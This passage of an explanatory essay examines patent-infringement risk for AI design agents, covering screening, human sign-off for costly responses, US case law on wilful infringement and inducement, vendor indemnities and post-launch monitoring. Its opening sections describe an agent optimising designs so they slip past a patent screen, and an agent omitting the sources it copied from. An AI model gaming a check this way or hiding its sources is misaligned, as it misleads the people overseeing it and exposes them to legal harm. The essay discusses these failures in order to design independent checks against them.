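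Selecting for quality can make matters worse, since patents may cover a larger share of the best designs. If a covered survivor were three times as likely as any other to become the final design, the chance that a patent covers the final design would be

3 × 600 / (3 × 600 + 7,650) ≈ 19%.

Selecting for quality alone, without optimising against the screen, would give about 9%.

The main remedy is a separate final check that the agent can't consult while designing. The check should run its own search and read the design files rather than rely on the agent's description. Suppose it also passes 25% of covered designs and wrongly flags 15% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the first screen's. It would reduce the 600 covered survivors to 150 and the 7,650 others to about 6,500, so patents would cover 2.3% of the remaining designs. If the final check used the same model and database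 as the first screen, it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes and help much less.

The final check also has to stay separate. If the agent can revise and resubmit a design whenever the check rejects it, the check becomes another target for optimisation. The builder could limit the number of submissions and count a design as the same one if only its description has changed. The agent needs to know which claim blocked its design so that it can design around that claim, but it doesn't need the screen's numerical scores.

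It can be hard to notice that an agent has started to exploit a screen. Designs that the builder planted earlier would still pass 25% of the time, because the agent didn't write them. In the example, the final check would flag 19% of the surviving designs, up only slightly from 17%, because most of its flags are false alarms. A better test is to ask the optimised agent for designs that fall under a known claim, reward it for getting them through the screen, and have a person count how many covered designs pass.

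## Acting on a finding, and on rights that appear later

When the final check flags a design, the company can change the design, license the patent, wait for it to expire, challenge it, ask a lawyer for an opinion, go ahead and set money aside for damages, or abandon the design. An agent can safely take steps that only make it do less, such as dropping a candidate or postponing a synthesis. A person should decide on anything that commits the company or risks infringing.

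| Response | What the agent can do alone | What needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign | Change the design and screen it again | Approving a change to the user's requirements |
| License | Identify the owner and estimate a fee | Contacting the owner and signing |
| Wait for expiry | Work out the date and put the design on hold | Delaying a launch |
| Challenge the patent | Look for earlier publications | Filing the challenge |
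| Get an opinion | Draft the claim chart | Giving the opinion |
| Proceed and set money aside | Estimate the damages | The whole decision |
| Abandon | Drop one candidate among many | Cancelling a product |

Redesign is usually the best choice while the design is still a file, because an agent can try hundreds of variants in less time than a lawyer takes to read one patent. Each variant must be fully screened again, since a change that avoids one claim can bring the design under another. Redesigning a product that is already on sale costs much more and doesn't undo past infringement.

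A licence makes sense if the patented feature is worth more than the fee, or if a technical standard makes the patent unavoidable. It should name the owner's related applications, so that the parties don't argue later about claims the owner obtains from them. However, the owner may refuse, and a letter asking for a licence proves the company knew about the patent.

The agent loses little by waiting if the patent has only months left. It has to check for extensions, which are common for drugs, and must not make the product before the patent expires, even to build up stock. It also shouldn't start work as soon as an owner misses a renewal fee, because in the United States the owner has six more months to pay and can sometimes revive the patent after that.

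A successful challenge to a patent removes the obstacle for everyone. The European Patent Office accepts oppositions for nine months after grant. In the United States, a company can ask the patent office to reconsider a granted patent based on earlier patents and publications, but getting a review has become harder. According to Patent Progress, the office's director, John Squires, had at one point refused to open a review in all 34 cases he had considered. A challenge also draws the owner's attention, and a company that loses one may be unable to use the same arguments in court.

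A formal opinion costs about $15,000 per patent. Suppose a flagged damper would earn $200,000 more than the best clear alternative, and the agent has to drop it unless a lawyer clears it. The opinion is then worth buying if the chance of clearance is more than

15,000 / 200,000 = 7.5%.

If a screen raised 77 false alarms for one design, as in the PatentFinder example, formal opinions on all of them would cost nearly $1.2 million. A lawyer should first spend an hour on each flag and write opinions only on the few that remain serious.

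Proceeding can be reasonable if a lawyer thinks the claim probably doesn't cover the product. But setting money aside doesn't give the company permission to use the patent, and a memo in which the company says it expects to lose and has budgeted for it would be very useful to the patent owner. The law firm Fredrikson describes a case in which the medical device company Zimmer copied the products of its competitor Stryker, competed aggressively and put off dealing with the legal consequences. The trial court awarded Stryker $76.1 million in damages and added $152.2 million as punishment. An appeals court removed the extra amount under a test that the Supreme Court rejected in 2016, and the trial court then tripled the damages again.

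### What the company knew

A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but knowledge can increase the damages, and it determines whether the company is liable for inducing others to infringe.

US courts may raise patent damages to as much as three times the original amount. According to Justia's *Halo Elecs., Inc. v. Pulse Elecs., Inc* (2016), to win this increase patent owners used to need clear and convincing evidence that the infringer had ignored an objectively high risk. An infringer could avoid the increase with a reasonable defence, even if its lawyers first thought of it for the trial. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Sughrue, culpability generally depends on what the infringer knew when it acted. A dated claim chart from before the launch should therefore count for more than an argument prepared years later.

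The Court also warned against increasing damages in "a typical infringement case", according to the National Law Review. Judges still have plenty of discretion, and in *Halo* the trial court again refused to increase the damages.

Inducement is different because it requires knowledge. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), concerns a French company's deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell its fryer, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find the French company's patent and wrote a letter concluding that Pentalpha's fryer didn't infringe any of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began supplying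 an American company that same month.

The Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. Ignoring a known risk is not enough, but wilful blindness is. A company is wilfully blind if it

- believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
- takes deliberate steps to avoid learning that fact.

Pentalpha met both conditions, and the strongest evidence was its silence towards its own lawyer.

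An agent could make the same omission without anyone intending it, for example by taking apart a competitor's damper in software, copying the mechanism and giving the screen a description that leaves out the source. This wouldn't be wilful blindness, because nobody at the company believes anything about the patent. Setting up the agent to leave out its sources would look much worse. The agent's log should record every product it studied, and both the screen and any lawyer should receive that list so that they can search the makers' patents first.

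A company doesn't have to consult a lawyer about each patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Advice of counsel* (2018), a patent owner can't use a company's failure to get legal advice to prove that it infringed wilfully or intended to induce infringement. This provision, section 298, refers only to advice of counsel, so it doesn't clearly protect a company whose own software flagged a patent and whose staff ignored the flag.

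### Thousands of weak hits

Some patent lawyers tell engineers not to read patents, because a company that has never heard of a patent can't easily infringe it wilfully. On this view, a screen is dangerous because it may record thousands of patents for each product, and if one later turns out to cover the product, its owner can show the jury that entry. An automatic software log may not be confidential in a lawsuit, even if a lawyer's letter on the same subject would be.

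The opposing view is that a weak hit proves little. In the PatentFinder example, only about one flag in 90 was correct, which is not a high probability of infringement. A record that the company examined a patent and found an element missing is also evidence of good faith. It is unclear whether a court would treat the company as knowing what was in an entry that nobody read.

A rough calculation suggests that the danger comes mainly from ignoring the log. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a patent covers a product, and that if it does, its owner would sue and win $10 million. As in the earlier example, the screen's search succeeds 90% of the time and its comparison 84%. For the screen's worst case, suppose also that the court triples the damages whenever the patent appears in the log, even if the screen marked it as clear.

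| What the company does | Expected damages |
| --- | --- |
| Runs no screen | $1 million |
| Runs the screen and redesigns whatever it correctly flags | $532,000 |
| Runs the screen and ignores it | $2.8 million |

Without the tripling, the middle figure would be $244,000. Either way, the saving is much larger than the $15,500 it would cost to have a lawyer check the false alarms for one design, though redesigning the product would add to the cost.

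A company that intends to act on its screen should generally keep the log, and one that doesn't might be better off without a screen. The log should give each hit's estimated probability and the reason for dismissing it, so that a 1% hit doesn't look like a 90% one. The company should decide in advance which hits go to a lawyer. Barnes & Thornburg suggest passing a product to lawyers when a certain number of moderately relevant patents turn up or when engineers can't design around a feature. The worst choice would be to switch off the log after a worrying result, because that might itself be a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth.

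### Who answers for the agent

An agent has no money and can't be sued, so a patent owner has to sue a company or a person. Suppose a furniture maker uses a start-up's design service, which runs on a large AI company's model, and the service designs a damper that infringes a patent.

The furniture maker infringes directly if it makes or sells the damper. The start-up infringes directly if its agent orders prototypes and tests them. If the start-up only supplies the design, it is liable for inducement only if it knows that making the damper infringes or is wilfully blind to that fact.

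The AI company is the hardest to hold liable. It probably knows nothing about the damper, and US law exempts sellers of ordinary goods with substantial non-infringing uses from liability for contributing to infringement. A general-purpose model has many such uses. The AI company faces more risk if a patent claims a design method, because its own servers may carry out the steps. When several companies each perform some of the steps, a court can hold one company responsible for every step if it directs or controls the others.

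Contracts can divide the cost differently, but they don't bind the patent owner. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for overseeing its agents and for what the agents do. If one of these agents built an infringing product, the patent owner could still sue anyone who had infringed.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could most cheaply have avoided it. For a design agent, this is usually the company that decides which designs go to the factory, since it can screen them first. The model provider should arguably share the cost when the same model gives one infringing design to many customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in its terms that its AI services may produce the same output for different customers.

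### What AI vendors will pay for

An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's legal defence and damages. Many AI vendors offer one to business customers, but the terms differ widely on patents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover claims that an output violates intellectual property rights, but exclude "the practice of a patented invention contained in an Output." Customers who make a patented compound that Claude suggested would have to pay for any resulting patent lawsuit themselves. OpenAI's terms have no such exclusion. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces a Google clause that covers only unmodified output, and Google Cloud lists the services its indemnity covers.

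| Vendor | What the indemnity says about patents | Exclusions that matter for design agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Excludes the practice of patented inventions | Modified or combined outputs; infringement the customer should have known about |
| OpenAI | Covers intellectual property rights in general | Modified, transformed or combined output; infringement the customer should have known about |
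| Google, from Law Insider | Covers intellectual property rights in general | Modified output; infringement the customer should have known about |
| AWS | Covers intellectual property rights in general | Claims that arise from the customer's own infringing inputs |

The AWS promise applies only to listed services. These include Amazon Bio Discovery, but not its academic tier.

The exclusions for modified and combined output could remove most of the protection for a design agent. A factory that turns a layout into a chip has arguably transformed the output and has certainly combined it with materials OpenAI didn't supply. Software nearly always runs alongside other companies' code.

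"Should have known" is also a lower standard than the one in *Global-Tech*. The U.S. Supreme Court described a person who should have known of a risk but didn't as merely negligent, which is not enough for inducement but may be enough to lose an indemnity. A log full of unread flags would help a vendor argue that the customer should have known, but a customer who ran no screen could face the same argument.

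Vendors can also withdraw their indemnities. The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers* reports that in February 2026 AWS stopped covering patent claims over audio and video formats in six media services. The law firm Fenwick warns that some indemnities are capped too low, and that a vendor's insurance may exclude AI infringement claims. In Bloomberg Government, Gregory Kline, the Thermo Fisher lawyer, advises companies to ask vendors directly about patents, since a copyright indemnity does not protect someone who uses a patented process.

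### Is it enough to pay afterwards?

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguish two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it and pay a price a court sets. A property rule normally protects a house, but the state can take the house for a road and pay compensation.

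Calabresi and Melamed favour liability rules where bargaining is likely to fail. If a town wants to build a park on land with hundreds of owners, each owner can hold out for most of the gain. A complex product can have the same problem. Josh Landau's article in Patent Progress cites estimates that about 250,000 patents might apply to a smartphone. Any owner with the power to stop sales could demand far more than its invention is worth.

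US patents once came close to having full property-rule protection, because courts almost always ordered infringers to stop. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the owner of a patent on an online market had won at trial, and the appeals court held that it should generally get such an order. The Supreme Court disagreed. An owner now has to show that

- it has suffered irreparable harm,
- money would not be adequate compensation,
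- the balance of hardships favours an order, and
- an order would not harm the public interest.

Since then, owners who compete with the infringer have usually still obtained court orders to stop the infringement, while those who only collect licence fees rarely have. An agent therefore can't assume that a court would let its user pay and carry on.

Mark Lemley, a law professor, goes further in *Ignoring Patents* (2008). He says that companies whose products have many components mostly ignore patents during development, and often ignore letters from patent owners until someone sues. He suggests that this may be what stops the patent system from crushing innovation in such industries. Landau says that large companies take a patent seriously once they know about it, and denies that they choose to infringe because it is cheaper. He says that they often can't find the relevant patents, and estimates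 that clearing one smartphone would take lawyers 1.5 million hours and cost $300 million.

A patent owner can object that paying afterwards usually means paying less. Suppose a fair licence would cost $1 million, but the owner has only a 30% chance of noticing the infringement and winning in court. The infringer then pays $300,000 on average. Tripling the damages every time would bring this to $900,000, but courts reserve that for the worst cases. The owner also has to pay for the lawsuit. Some owners don't want a fee. For a small manufacturer, the patent's main value may be the right to keep a large competitor out of the market.

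This objection seems right for any claim the screen has found, because the user can ask for a licence first. If a claim was secret or unwritten when the product launched, the best the company can do is pay afterwards, but it should contact the owner as soon as it finds out, without waiting for a lawsuit.

The difficult cases involve claims that a better search would have found. Lemley's defence of ignoring them depends partly on the cost of searching, and a language model can now read the claims of every US patent in force for about $5,250 per design at the price assumed earlier. For a single damper, that makes ignorance a much weaker excuse than it was in 2008. For a smartphone, Landau's point still applies, because most of the cost is in interpreting patents already found.

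### Watching for new patents

The US patent office publishes new patents every week, so the screen has to keep running after a product ships. Reading a year's new patents costs about $485 per design, as calculated earlier, but checking false alarms costs much more. If the model wrongly flags one new patent in a thousand, each design produces about 323 false alarms a year. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends an hour on each would charge about $65,000.

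A company with one important product can probably afford this. A company with a thousand shipped designs can't, so it should use an embedding search to choose the closest 1% of new patents for each design. Reading those for all the designs would cost about $4,850 a year and, at the same error rate, produce about 3,200 false alarms. This search will miss some patents from unexpected fields, so the company should still do the full reading for its best-selling designs. Barnes & Thornburg also suggest monitoring a competitor's patents once for several product lines.

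New patents aren't the only reason to look again. The screen should also watch for:

- new applications in the same families as patents it has already cleared;
- changes to the claims of a challenged patent;
- court rulings on the meaning of a term it relied on;
- licences that are about to end;
- plans to sell the product in another country.

Published applications give early warning, but knowing about one can also create liability. If the patent office later grants substantially the same claims, the owner of a US patent can demand a royalty for use between publication and grant from anyone who had actual notice of the application. That is a reason to have someone read a serious hit promptly, so the company can change its design before the grant.

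### Records and withdrawal

A new claim is much easier to deal with if the company can tell which products it affects. Besides the absent elements and evidence described earlier, the record for each version of a design should include the list of features, the databases searched and the model version. It should also show where the company made and sold the product, and in what quantities. Kline advises labeling any method that came from a language model, so that nobody has to work out from old emails when the company learned of a problem.

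Suppose the company has sold the drawer damper for eight months, relying on the damper's lack of a rubber cap to avoid a patent claim. The patent owner then obtains a new claim from a follow-on application. The new claim requires a housing, a piston, a fluid and "a spring", but doesn't require a cap. The damper's steel strip is a spring, so the damper meets the whole claim if "fluid" includes air. A search of the records for "rubber cap" finds this damper and every other design that the screen cleared for the same reason. The records should also show whether other agents reused the mechanism.

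The company doesn't owe damages under the new claim for dampers it sold before the grant, apart from any royalty for the period after publication. It would infringe by selling the remaining stock, even though it made those dampers before the grant. The agent can stop new production at once, because that is easy to reverse if the finding turns out to be wrong. A person should decide whether to recall products, redesign them or ask for a licence.

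Withdrawal is much easier if the company has planned for it:

- **Software.** Put any feature with a doubtful patent behind a switch, so that the company can turn it off for every user.
- **Chips.** Check before manufacture whether a software update could disable the circuit. If not, the company may need a licence for the chips already sold.
- **Molecules.** Track each batch so that the laboratory can stop using it and hold back the remaining stock.
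- **Instructions.** Keep a list of customers who received a manual, and send them a correction if it describes a patented method. Kline warns that failing to correct a manual promptly after a patent owner's letter can support a claim of inducement.

The company should also test how long these steps take. Pentalpha learned of the lawsuit over its fryers in April 1998 and then supplied two more American retailers. An automated ordering system could likewise continue for weeks after notice of a lawsuit if nobody had connected it to the legal department's inbox.
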